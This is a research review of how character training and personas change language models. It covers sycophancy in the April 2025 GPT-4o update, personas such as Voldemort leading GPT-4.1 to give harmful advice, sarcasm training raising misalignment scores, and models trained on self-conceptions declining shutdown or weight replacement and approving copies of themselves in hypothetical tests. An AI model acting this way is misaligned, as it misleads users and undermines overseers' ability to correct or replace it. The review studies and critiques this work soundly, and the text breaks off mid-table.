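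To give a model a character, developers write a list of traits, called a constitution, and train the model to answer in line with it. *Side Effects of Character Training*, on the programme of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines what else changes. It compares 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different constitution. The constitutions include loving, sarcasm, poeticism, goodness and misalignment. The researchers scored every version on all 11 constitutions, which gives 11 scores for the intended trait and 110 for side effects.

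The scores come from a method introduced in *EigenBench* (2025). Models respond to moral dilemmas, and other models from the same group judge which of two anonymous responses fits a constitution better. A statistical model turns these choices into the trust that each judge places in each model, and trust from highly trusted judges counts for more. A version's gain over the original model is then:

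gain = 400 × log₁₀(its share of trust ÷ the original model's share)

A gain of 120 points means about twice the original's share. On average, training on a constitution raised the score for that constitution by 156 points. But every version except the one trained on goodness, including the loving one, scored lower for goodness than the original. The original had already been trained to be helpful and harmless, so almost any further training may have weakened the effect of that earlier training.

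The most surprising side effect was that the sarcastic version gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the version trained on misalignment. Taken at face value, this would mean that training the model to be sarcastic had also changed its values.

However, the judges may have mistaken the tone for the values. In one dilemma, an AI system running a city's traffic considers hiding its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic version began by mocking the idea that this could be "ethical governance", which seems to criticize the concealment. The misalignment constitution also includes taking pleasure in people's discomfort, and sarcasm can look like that whatever the speaker recommends. The method also gives more weight to judges that score well on a constitution themselves. For misalignment, it therefore gives the most weight to the most misaligned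 models, a problem the researchers acknowledge.

One result counts against this explanation. When the researchers prompted the original model to be sarcastic instead of training it, its misalignment score did not rise in the same way, and the judges recognised the irony as a performance. Either the training changed more than the tone, or it produced a harsher sarcasm that the judges were less able to recognise. Asking judges to compare plain restatements of the recommendations would help show which is right.

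*Context Awareness* offers some evidence that doesn't depend on the same scores. It took models trained on the 11 characters and fine-tuned them again on data that cause emergent misalignment. With Qwen 2.5 7B, every character, even those with no obvious connection to safety, reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, most characters had a similar effect, but sarcasm made the misalignment much worse. So the same manner can have opposite effects in different models, which makes a general rule about sarcasm unlikely.

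Side effects can also be selective. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that Gemma models trained to avoid financial risk also became much more cautious with computing time, but only slightly more cautious with lives or another user's money. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) found that steering one Big Five trait changed others, even after the researchers had removed the overlap between their vectors. Making a warmth vector independent of a sycophancy vector might therefore not stop steering one behaviour from changing the other.

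### Adopting a voice without its values

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed Personascope to measure separately how fully a model adopts a persona and how much its values change. Persona-adoption depth is high if the model says it is the character and keeps saying so when questioned. Value drift is high if the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests or gives less ethical answers. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an LLM judge scores the responses.

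They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| **32 biographical examples in the prompt** | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| **Fine-tuning, active only with a trigger** | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| **Ordinary fine-tuning** | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| **System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort."** | 0.85 | 0.18 |
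| **System prompt that also asks for answers in character** | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Each version introduced itself as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused, while the one with the full system prompt gave advice. Giving the model only the name made it adopt the character more deeply than fine-tuning did, with less than half the drift. A model can therefore speak as a villain without acting much like one, and telling it to answer in character seems to give it more of the villain's values.

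Spiral, a mystical persona that some GPT-4o users had encountered, showed the clearest separation between tone and stance. Its adoption depth was 0.81, but it refused all 40 harmful requests and its value drift was close to zero.

The drift score mainly covers safety, so it can't show that the rest of a model's stance stayed the same. A model playing Marie Curie also scored close to zero, but its opinions about radiation or careers in science might have changed without affecting the score.

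Berczi and colleagues found no case of high drift with low adoption, and conclude that behaviour doesn't change unless the model adopts the identity. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they tested only models that they or others had given a persona. A model that gives dangerous medical advice while still calling itself an AI assistant would be a counterexample. The samples were also small, with eight responses per question in most configurations.

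### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can miss a change of stance even when they take many measurements. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release.

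| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated tests of ability, chat and personality** | Generally good | None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| **Conversations with expert testers** | Some felt the model was slightly off | Some worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| **Trial with a small number of users** | Users seemed to like the model | It lacked measures that would reveal sycophancy in enough detail |

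OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them could pass. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had noticed the change of tone, but the company had no measurement of whether the advice had changed too. More trials of the same kind might not have helped, since users may like an answer because it agrees with them.

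The episode doesn't show that the new tone caused the new stance. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks these changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A reward based on ratings could therefore make a model both friendlier and more compliant without either causing the other. OpenAI also published no figures for the size of the change.

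### Same content, different tone

Tone seems to change without changing stance when the manner isn't associated with particular opinions and the model doesn't have to choose between pleasing the user and being right. Models trained to sound cold, with neutral and concise replies, met the first condition and remained about as accurate as the originals. Warmth is associated with agreement in much human writing, and warm models did worst when users were sad or mistaken.

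A model's manner can also change greatly while some measures of its stance stay the same. Pope and colleagues examined a model trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The character of its written responses changed completely, but it agreed with narcissistic statements about as much as before. This result comes from one questionnaire and may not extend to the advice the model gives.

To show that tone itself changes stance, researchers need training answers with the same content in different tones. The warm and cold rewrites came close, but nobody verified the content of most of them. A stronger experiment would train four copies of one model on the same questions, each containing a user's mistake.

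| | Corrects the mistake | Accepts the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Copy A | Copy B |
| **Cold** | Copy C | Copy D |

Copies A and C learn the same content in different tones, so a difference in their later advice would be an effect of tone. Copies A and B learn different content in the same tone, so comparing their advice shows how large an effect the content has. Under the thin-layer view, A and C will give the same advice, while under the character view they may differ, especially on matters the training didn't cover, such as whether to praise a user's bad poem.

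The researchers would have to make sure that the two answers in each training pair make the same claims and are similar in length. In testing, they could grade the model's answers against a key, or have another model restate them in a neutral tone before a judge compares the advice. They would also need to check the restatements, since an inaccurate one could change the stance.

Collecting several replies to each question would also reduce the noise, and by much more than scoring the same replies again. In Kaplan's comparisons of fine-tuned models, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variation between paired replies, and inconsistent scoring for at most 16%.

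The researchers could show that any difference between A and C is small by following Kaplan, who sets a margin of 5 percentage points and checks whether the whole 90% interval lies inside it. In one of his comparisons, the estimated change was −2.3 points and the interval ran from −4.3 to 0, so he could rule out a change larger than the margin. If a study of tone met this standard and included questions from sad or mistaken users, it would be good evidence that a model had become warmer without changing its advice.

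## Does a trained manner hold when the model is pushed out of it?

A one-line system prompt and a round of fine-tuning can both make a model sarcastic, and a single answer may not show which one did. Many people would still call the prompted sarcasm a role and the trained sarcasm a change in the model. One way to tell them apart is to pressure the model to drop the sarcasm, for example by having a user tell it to stop acting. An actor playing a cynic drops the cynicism offstage, so if the model stays sarcastic, sarcasm is presumably its new default.

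In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that traits a model has learned more deeply than a role should replace its existing idea of how it behaves when it isn't playing one.

### Training a character

Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to have each of 11 personas, among them sarcastic, poetic, mathematical, loving and misaligned. They did this in three stages:

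1. They wrote a constitution for each persona, with about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous persona is about gently teasing the user.
2. They distilled the behaviour from a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air. The teacher answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the model to favour the teacher's answers.
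3. They had the distilled model produce introspective data. It wrote 10,000 texts about its own character and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and they fine-tuned it on all 12,000.

The introspective texts add details that the constitution lacks. A nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Maiya and colleagues think such details help a model learn a fuller character than ten statements can describe.

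This last stage affects how to interpret any later pressure test, because it trains the model to describe the persona as its own character. When the model is then asked to answer as its true self, it is doing something it has already practised.

### Which traits a model prefers to show

Because self-reports predict behaviour poorly, Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences, which are inferred from what the model does. They used a system prompt to give the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instruct it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and an LLM judge decided which trait the answer showed. The traits came from a list of about 150, so 25,000 judged responses gave roughly 330 comparisons per trait.

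The researchers converted the results to Elo scores, a system best known from chess. The scores of two traits, A and B, give the chance that the model shows A:

chance of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

If "supportive" scores 1,200 and "pedantic" 1,000, the model should show the supportive trait in about 76% of their meetings.

Before training, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial and Gemma more excitable. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits was 0.44, and training on the loving constitution raised it to 0.87. The scores also spread further apart, so the models' preferences had become stronger. Training suppressed opposing traits too, although the constitutions list only desired ones.

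The rise to 0.87 is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the models acquired the same character. All three had learned to imitate the same teacher following the same constitution, so they should have become more alike. That teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the judge, and it may be especially good at recognising loving answers that resemble its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging can be circular and recommend checking the results with human raters. Most traits of this kind also describe a manner, so a preference for being supportive, for example, doesn't determine what the model will recommend.

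### Asking the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 prompts, then answer them again with an added instruction to abandon any role-play and respond as itself. They used eight versions of this instruction. A persona's manner counted as having survived if a classifier trained on the ordinary answers could identify which of the 11 personas the new answers showed.

Personas created by a system prompt often reverted to the style of a generic helpful assistant. Steering worked much better in Llama and Gemma, but it worked poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning gave the best average result across the three models, and adding the introspective data improved on distillation alone.

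The comparison with prompting isn't quite fair. The prompted model has a system prompt that tells it to adopt a persona and a user who tells it to stop, so dropping the persona may only mean that it follows the user's instruction, whereas the fine-tuned model has no persona instruction in its prompt. A fairer comparison would use a system prompt that describes the persona as the model's real character and tells the model to keep it if a user objects.

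The classifier also had no label for a generic assistant. If a loving model went back to being one, the classifier might still have labeled it loving, because that was the closest of the 11 labels.

In another perturbation, prefill, the original model with no persona wrote the first answer in a conversation. The user then asked for more, and the fine-tuned model had to continue from this example of the old manner. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

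| | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Even the distilled models usually returned to their persona, and the fully trained ones nearly always did. The improvement might come from introspection or simply from the extra training. Training on another 12,000 ordinary answers in the persona's voice might have worked as well, and Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount and source of the data to find out. They report no results for prompted or steered models in this test, so their claim that fine-tuning is more robust than those methods rests on how models responded to instructions to drop the role.

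### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Maiya and colleagues also compared the three methods on coherence, using GLM 4.5 Air to judge pairs of answers. Character-trained answers beat steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Steered answers could be wildly exaggerated, and one sarcastic reply about vaccines broke down into a long string of hyphenated insults in capitals. Character training beat prompting in 89% of comparisons with Llama and 93% with Qwen, but only 57% with Gemma.

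In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly each method induces the Big Five traits when nothing opposes those traits. Their prompts included example answers for every trait. The unmodified models' scores differed between runs, so they subtracted a baseline measured in the same run.

The table shows their results averaged over the five traits. Trait scores run from 0 to 1, and the knowledge test is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

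| | Change in trait score | Change in MMLU accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B, prompting** | +0.69 | −7 |
| **Gemma 2 2B, steering** | +0.39 | −26 |
| **Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning** | +0.74 | −7 |
| **Llama 3 8B, prompting** | +0.65 | −2 |
| **Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning** | +0.75 | −1 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning induces traits most strongly but reduces ability more than prompting does. The averages only partly support this. Fine-tuning and prompting lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount. On GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks, Gemma did worse when fine-tuned than when prompted, while Llama did slightly better. Fine-tuning's lead in trait scores comes entirely from agreeableness, which it raised by 0.95 or more in both models, while prompting raised it by 0.50 and 0.32. Across the other four traits, prompting was slightly ahead.

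Gemma's 0.97 rise in agreeableness is possible only if the model started at 0.03 or lower. But *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which also found prompting superior, reports that models are already agreeable without steering, which leaves little room for an increase. The two studies evidently measure different things under the same name, so combining their rankings of the methods would be unwise.

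The Personascope tests contradict Maiya and colleagues more directly. In these tests, a system prompt made GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Voldemort more thoroughly than fine-tuning did. Berczi and colleagues found that a system prompt also worked at least as well as fine-tuning for Stalin, even when they asked the model to step out of character and say what it really is. A reader of their post doubted this because of Maiya and colleagues' findings, and asked whether larger models are just better at following system prompts.

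That may be part of the answer, since Maiya and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion weights. The measures also differ. Personascope measures whether the model still claims to be Voldemort, while Maiya and colleagues' classifier is used to detect a manner in answers to ordinary questions. The choice of model matters too, since with a system prompt Llama-3.3-70B reached an adoption depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training may make Claude resist other personas.

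The wording of a prompt that pushes a model out of character can change the result completely. When a fine-tuned model was asked to step out of character and describe itself, it gave the target answer 80% of the time if the question was leading, but never if it was open. A claim that a persona survives pressure therefore needs to be tested with several wordings.

### Returning to the default over long conversations

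A model's default manner might be better defined as the one it returns to when nothing prompts a different one, rather than one that resists instructions. The ordinary assistant manner would not count as a default if it had to resist instructions, because one system prompt can make most models sarcastic. Long conversations test whether a model returns to a manner without being told to.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and a vampire, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests for recipes or travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each point. This let them measure the effect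 of length without running a new long conversation for every question.

The personas faded in knowledge, style and consistency, and they faded faster when users asked for practical help. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a persona. Every conversation fitted easily within the models' context windows, so the system prompt was still in context.

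Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, measured the return to the default more precisely. They wrote system prompts for a sarcastic persona and a cold one, and replayed 100 fixed scripts of 100 user messages each to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a third condition that had no persona, this produced 90,000 replies. An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as empathy and inappropriate communication. At every turn, the researchers compared the persona's reply with the default model's reply to the same message:

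distance = |persona's score − default's score|

They averaged this over the qualities relevant to each persona.

| | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm. All three models became warmer under the cold prompt but stayed much closer to the requested manner than to their default. The judge's empathy scores had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.54 for its scores of how human the model seemed, so the evidence about empathy is stronger.

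Part of the drift may have a technical cause. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which limits how much of a long conversation the model receives. If the window cut off the early replies, the model lost its best examples of the persona. The scripts were also fixed in advance, so the simulated users never reacted to being mocked.

The subject of the conversation also mattered. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona moved 1.55 points closer to the default in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health, compared with 0.67 in those about entertainment. But serious subjects don't always move a model towards its default. Therapy-like conversations moved models without a persona away from it along the Assistant Axis.

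Gemini's sarcasm came from a system prompt alone and hardly faded in 100 turns, which makes persistence a doubtful sign of depth. In a separate test, Gemini complied with a harmful persona in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it every time and DeepSeek's service blocked it. Gemini may simply have followed its system prompt more faithfully than the others. Neither study followed a fine-tuned persona through a long conversation, so it is unclear whether character training would have lasted longer.

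### End states in conversations between models

If a default is where a model ends up when left alone, it should show when two copies of the model talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started in a region similar to other models' and moved to a region distinct to that model. When they repeated selected debates, the replies ended in comparable regions. The pattern remained without the instruction to argue for or against the topic.

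Ko and Geiping tried to show that these regions are distinct by dividing the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own end points. They treated a score above 1 as separation, and every model scored above 1. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each group. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2. Five of the eight models scored between 1.5 and 2.05, so this score is good evidence of separation only for Gemini Flash, which scored 4.08.

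The judged traits give clearer evidence of separate manners. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, with an average score of 0.33 against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Other models began to do the same when they debated Claude Haiku. A partner's manner can therefore push a model out of its own, even without an instruction to change.

Ko and Geiping measured stance separately by having each model fill in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen moved towards neutral positions whichever side they had to defend. Copies of Grok on opposite sides became similar in their embeddings but still disagreed. The stances are self-reported, but they fit the idea that two speakers can share a manner without sharing an opinion.

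### When the system prompt disappears

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had just completed a series of automated checks that kept it running when it stopped answering as Paul and told its user that it couldn't message him. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetitive checks had made the agent gradually lose its persona, but the failure never recurred in 46 attempts that kept the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident.

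The cause was that the software supplied the persona when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the model still received the whole earlier conversation. Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault and had the agent perform between one and 15 automated checks before a person wrote to it. Something went wrong in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the persona every time. Failure occurred after as few as one check, and more checks didn't make it more likely. Putting the persona back restored Paul in all ten sessions that tested this.

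The persona didn't always end when the system prompt was removed. Right after a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, the agent never spoke of Paul as someone else in 20 sessions. Fraile Navarro notes that the automated checks also differed from this conversation in content, so either the content or the automation might explain the result.

The change was also easy to miss. After a user contradicted the agent, it sometimes went back to chatting normally. When Fraile Navarro then asked 18 such agents who was speaking, one answered as Paul and 17 as Claude. He also asked 17 agents with the persona in place, and all of them answered as Paul. He developed this coding scheme after the coders had disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar contrast, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

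The results cover one model and one software system. The model reverted from a prompted identity to its trained default, as the hypothesis about depth predicts. The results also show that an agent can keep a suitable manner after its description of itself has changed, so the persistence of one is poor evidence that the other has persisted.

### New questions and new contexts

A persona that holds up under pressure on familiar questions might still have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using prompts that describe a person and ask for a choice between answers A and B. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as tolerance of risk, and measured the effect on the log odds of A, which is ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B).

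For example, if a cautious person chooses A 50% of the time and a bold one 73%, the log odds are 0 and 1, so the effect is 1. In the simplest account, training multiplies every such effect by the same number. A multiplier of 2 would raise this effect to 2, and the bold person would choose A 88% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven pairs of models before and after training. They estimated the multipliers from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. A single multiplier predicted the effects on the new questions fairly well. Using separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question improved the predictions modestly, but the improvement was statistically reliable only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

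These patterns rarely carried over from one model to another. Separate multipliers taken from one pair of models and adjusted only in overall strength for another predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made predictions worse, and in all six pairs tested, re-estimating the multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones. Changing only the example answers often did not make predictions worse.

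The study concerns personas in prompts, and its forced-choice questions measure stance rather than manner. Still, its results are a reason not to generalise from one test of pressure, because a persona's effects can be regular enough to predict new answers under one wording yet need measuring again when the wording changes.

### Strong training or changed values?

A trained manner can persist because the training was strong, whatever the training was about. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of answers that each end with a remark about the weather. The model might keep making these remarks after a user tells it to drop any role, and in a conversation that another model began. Its manner would then pass both of Maiya and colleagues' tests, but nobody would conclude that its values had changed.

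Their results don't rule out this explanation. They say that only three of the 11 personas relate directly to values, and that character training changes manner more than content. The F1 scores average over all 11, so a poetic model that keeps using metaphors counts as much as a misaligned one that keeps giving bad advice.

Their tests of ability give slight evidence that some content changed as well. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after training on the loving constitution. The drop resembles the effect of warmth training on the same test, though here the questions were multiple-choice. Llama's score barely moved and Gemma's rose by almost three points, so the drop isn't a general effect of a loving character. The tests also didn't measure whether the persona holds under pressure, because nobody told the models to drop it.

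Luz de Araujo and colleagues offer the best evidence that manner and stance can persist or fade together. At the start of a conversation, models with a persona were more willing than the default model to follow harmful requests. As the persona faded, they refused more often and became more like the default. This doesn't show that the manner maintained the stance, because both might have changed as the system prompt lost influence over the conversation. Cross-constitution scores, which suggested that sarcasm training also raised misalignment, have the further problem that judges may mistake tone for values.

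A trained manner might persist because the training was strong or because the model's values changed. To tell these apart, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal numbers of examples, one to be loving and the other to add the remarks about the weather. If both habits survived the same pressure equally well, persistence would measure how much training a habit had received. Researchers could also restate the loving copy's advice in neutral language and compare it before training, after training and under pressure. If the advice stayed the same while the loving manner persisted, the training would have given the model a lasting way of speaking without changing its advice.

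## Is what a model says about itself evidence of who it is?

Character training teaches a model to describe its persona as its own character, and the training would produce much the same words whether or not the description was accurate. The same problem applies to any statement a model makes about itself.

A model can claim to be a particular model, as in "I am Claude, made by Anthropic", and anyone can compare this with the developer's records. It can also describe how training has changed it, as in "I refuse fewer requests than I used to", and researchers can check this by testing the model before and after training. Personality questionnaires test neither claim, and they often fail to predict what models do.

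### Models that name the wrong developer

Some early chat models misidentified themselves. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese what it was, and GPT-4 sometimes called itself GPT-3. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, which led people to suspect that it was ChatGPT under another name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) studied such mistakes systematically and called them identity confusion.

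The researchers prepared 77 questions for 27 models and stopped questioning a model after its first mistake about its identity. Seven models (26%) made a mistake. This figure measures how many models could be confused, but not how often, because a model that gave one wrong answer counted the same as one that was always wrong.

Li and colleagues argue that a model doesn't know its own name unless fine-tuning teaches it, and that it otherwise relies on its pre-training text, which mentions many other models. To find out whether models that gave another model's name were copies, they compared the words and parts of speech in different models' answers. Versions of the same model wrote alike, but the models that gave wrong names had distinct patterns, so they concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations. This is good evidence that the companies weren't simply serving another company's model,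 but weaker evidence against partial copying, because a few of ChatGPT's answers in the training data might teach a model the name without the style.

Newer models still make these mistakes. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts designed to elicit them. One prompt asks how the label on a future museum exhibit about the model would name its developer. Another comes from a user who has forgotten which model they subscribe to. The researchers ran ten conversations per prompt with each model, but used only nine of the prompts for models that couldn't read images. If a model avoided the question, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions.

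An LLM judge then decided whether the model had identified itself correctly, made a false claim directly, made one indirectly (as a guess or in a story), or given no clear answer. The researchers calculated two rates:

strict rate = direct false claims ÷ all conversations

lenient rate = (direct + indirect false claims) ÷ all conversations

| Model | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 82% | 96% |
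| **Qwen3.5-Plus** | 74% | 92% |
| **Step-3.5-Flash** | 66% | 81% |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | 61% | 69% |
| **Qwen3.6-Plus** | 14% | 16% |
| **Kimi-K2.6** | 11% | 13% |
| **GPT-5.4-Nano** | 1% | 1% |
| **Grok-4.1-fast** | 0% | 0% |

The models that got their maker wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Because the prompts were meant to cause mistakes, the rates don't measure how often these models misidentify themselves in ordinary use. The lenient rate also counts fiction that the user asked for. In one prompt, for example, the user plays a film detective who must point at the organisation that made the model. Qwen3.5-Plus named the wrong one in all ten conversations, but never as a direct claim about itself. Krishna and Jain checked some of the verdicts by hand and found that the judge separated direct from indirect claims inconsistently, so the strict rates are less reliable than the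 lenient ones.

Although the study is about consistency, both rates measure accuracy, and a model can be consistently wrong.

### Why a wrong name shows so little

Krishna and Jain suggest that a wrong name may be a sign of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. A model could also give the wrong name because its pre-training text includes conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4's mistake shows that a wrong name needn't involve another company. Text collected before a model's release may contain far more about its predecessors than about the model itself.

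A correct name is also weak evidence of origin. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity correctly, with the same prepared introduction. Kimi's strict rate fell from 61% to 11% in one version, perhaps because its developers had added training on its identity. The same training could teach a model distilled from a competitor to give its new owner's name.

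The name a model gives is also weak evidence of how it behaves. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite named the wrong developer in all ten conversations with the forgetful subscriber, but in none of the ten about the museum. The weights were the same throughout, so the name depended on the prompt. Researchers could test whether the wrong name matters by asking for advice in both kinds of conversation. If the advice were the same, the wrong name would be a mistake about one fact rather than a sign of a different character.

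### Training five self-conceptions

A model's name is only a label, but its idea of what "I" refers to might affect its decisions. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* tested this by training five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, to have each of five self-conceptions.

For each self-conception, the researchers used 1,200 questions and answers about what the model is, what counts as the same individual, and when it ends. They had another model remove any answer that expressed a preference, intention or value judgement, or claimed to be conscious. For instance, an answer could state that the model ends when the last copy of its weights disappears, but not that this would be bad.

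The researchers then described a plan to end one part of the model's deployment, such as replacing its weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The plan wouldn't affect the quality of its work, and the model had to approve or decline it. For each self-conception, the table gives the average rate at which models declined the plan that would end what "I" refers to under that self-conception.

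| Self-conception | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends | Original models declined | Trained models declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | The exact trained parameters | No copy of them exists | 53% | 71% |
| **Instance** | This running process and its conversation | The process stops | 29% | 62% |
| **Family** | All versions and successors in the series | The series has no members left | 39% | 82% |
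| **Goal** | The outcome the model is working towards | No system pursues it | 69% | 69% |
| **Preference** | The model's stable preferences | Nothing has them | 97% | 91% |

The paper reports that every self-conception produced an increase over the original models, of between 8 and 52 percentage points. However, these increases are close to the gaps between each trained version and the other four. The averages in the table, which come from the paper's results for individual models, show that only three self-conceptions made models more protective of what they had learned to call "I" when compared with the originals. The original models already declined almost every plan to replace their preferences, so that rate had little room to rise. Some of the original rates are also uncertain, because gpt-oss refused to answer most of these questions before training.

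The clearer effect was that models became less protective of what they no longer counted as themselves. The original models declined to have their weights replaced 53% of the time, and the Family versions 5% of the time. This follows from training the Family versions to identify as a series of models, which can survive the loss of one set of weights.

The researchers also presented each model with a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and give its work to a replacement. The Weights versions approved 74% of the time if the replacement was an identical copy, but only 18% of the time if it was an unrelated model. The original models showed no such preference, approving 47% of the time for an identical copy and 58% for an unrelated model. Four of the self-conceptions allow "I" to exist in several places at once, and all 20 models trained on them approved more often when the replacement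 was identical. The Instance versions, which were trained to treat a copy as someone else, rarely approved either plan.

This is the study's best evidence that the training taught the models more than some sentences. The training answers described what "I" was, and the models applied that description to a decision the answers didn't cover.

The evidence on self-copying is less consistent. The original models approved making an extra copy of themselves that had no practical benefit in 15% of cases. The average rose to between 42% and 53% with the four self-conceptions that allow several copies. But Gemma's rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 69% to 12% or less with every self-conception.

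All of these decisions were answers to hypothetical questions, and none of the models had tools or control over a real system. The study therefore shows that training a model's statements about itself changes what it says it would choose, but it doesn't show whether the training changes what the model would do. The training may also have been less neutral than intended. Human writing usually treats the end of a self as a loss, so telling a model when it "ends" may imply a preference without stating one. As a control, researchers could train a model on the same statements about another AI system. If it then protected that system's weights, the effect would not depend on the statements being in the first person.

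### Reporting the side effects of fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer support might want to know whether it has also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Asking the model would take less work than rerunning every safety test. Earlier researchers had trained models to describe behaviour deliberately added through fine-tuning. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, investigated whether models could also report unintended changes.

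They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published, and tested them on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. They measured the change in a category as:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

A shift between −0.08 and 0.08 counted as largely unchanged, and a shift above 0.08 counted as riskier. These labels can be fragile when a category is small. The smallest had only 20 requests, so if two answers each moved up by one point, the average would rise by 0.1 and the label would change.

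The researchers then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that lets a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They trained it on many fine-tuned models with known changes, then attached it to models it hadn't been trained on. Their own version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), processes the original model's activations separately from the changes that fine-tuning makes to them.

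The researchers compared the adapters against a probe, a simple classifier that assigns a label based on the model's internal activations. The table shows how often each method correctly identified a model as safer, unchanged or riskier, averaged over Qwen and Gemma.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned model without an adapter** | 21% | 25% | 27% |
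| **Random guessing** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Always the commonest label in training** | 59% | 44% | 50% |
| **Probe** | 59% | 65% | 46% |
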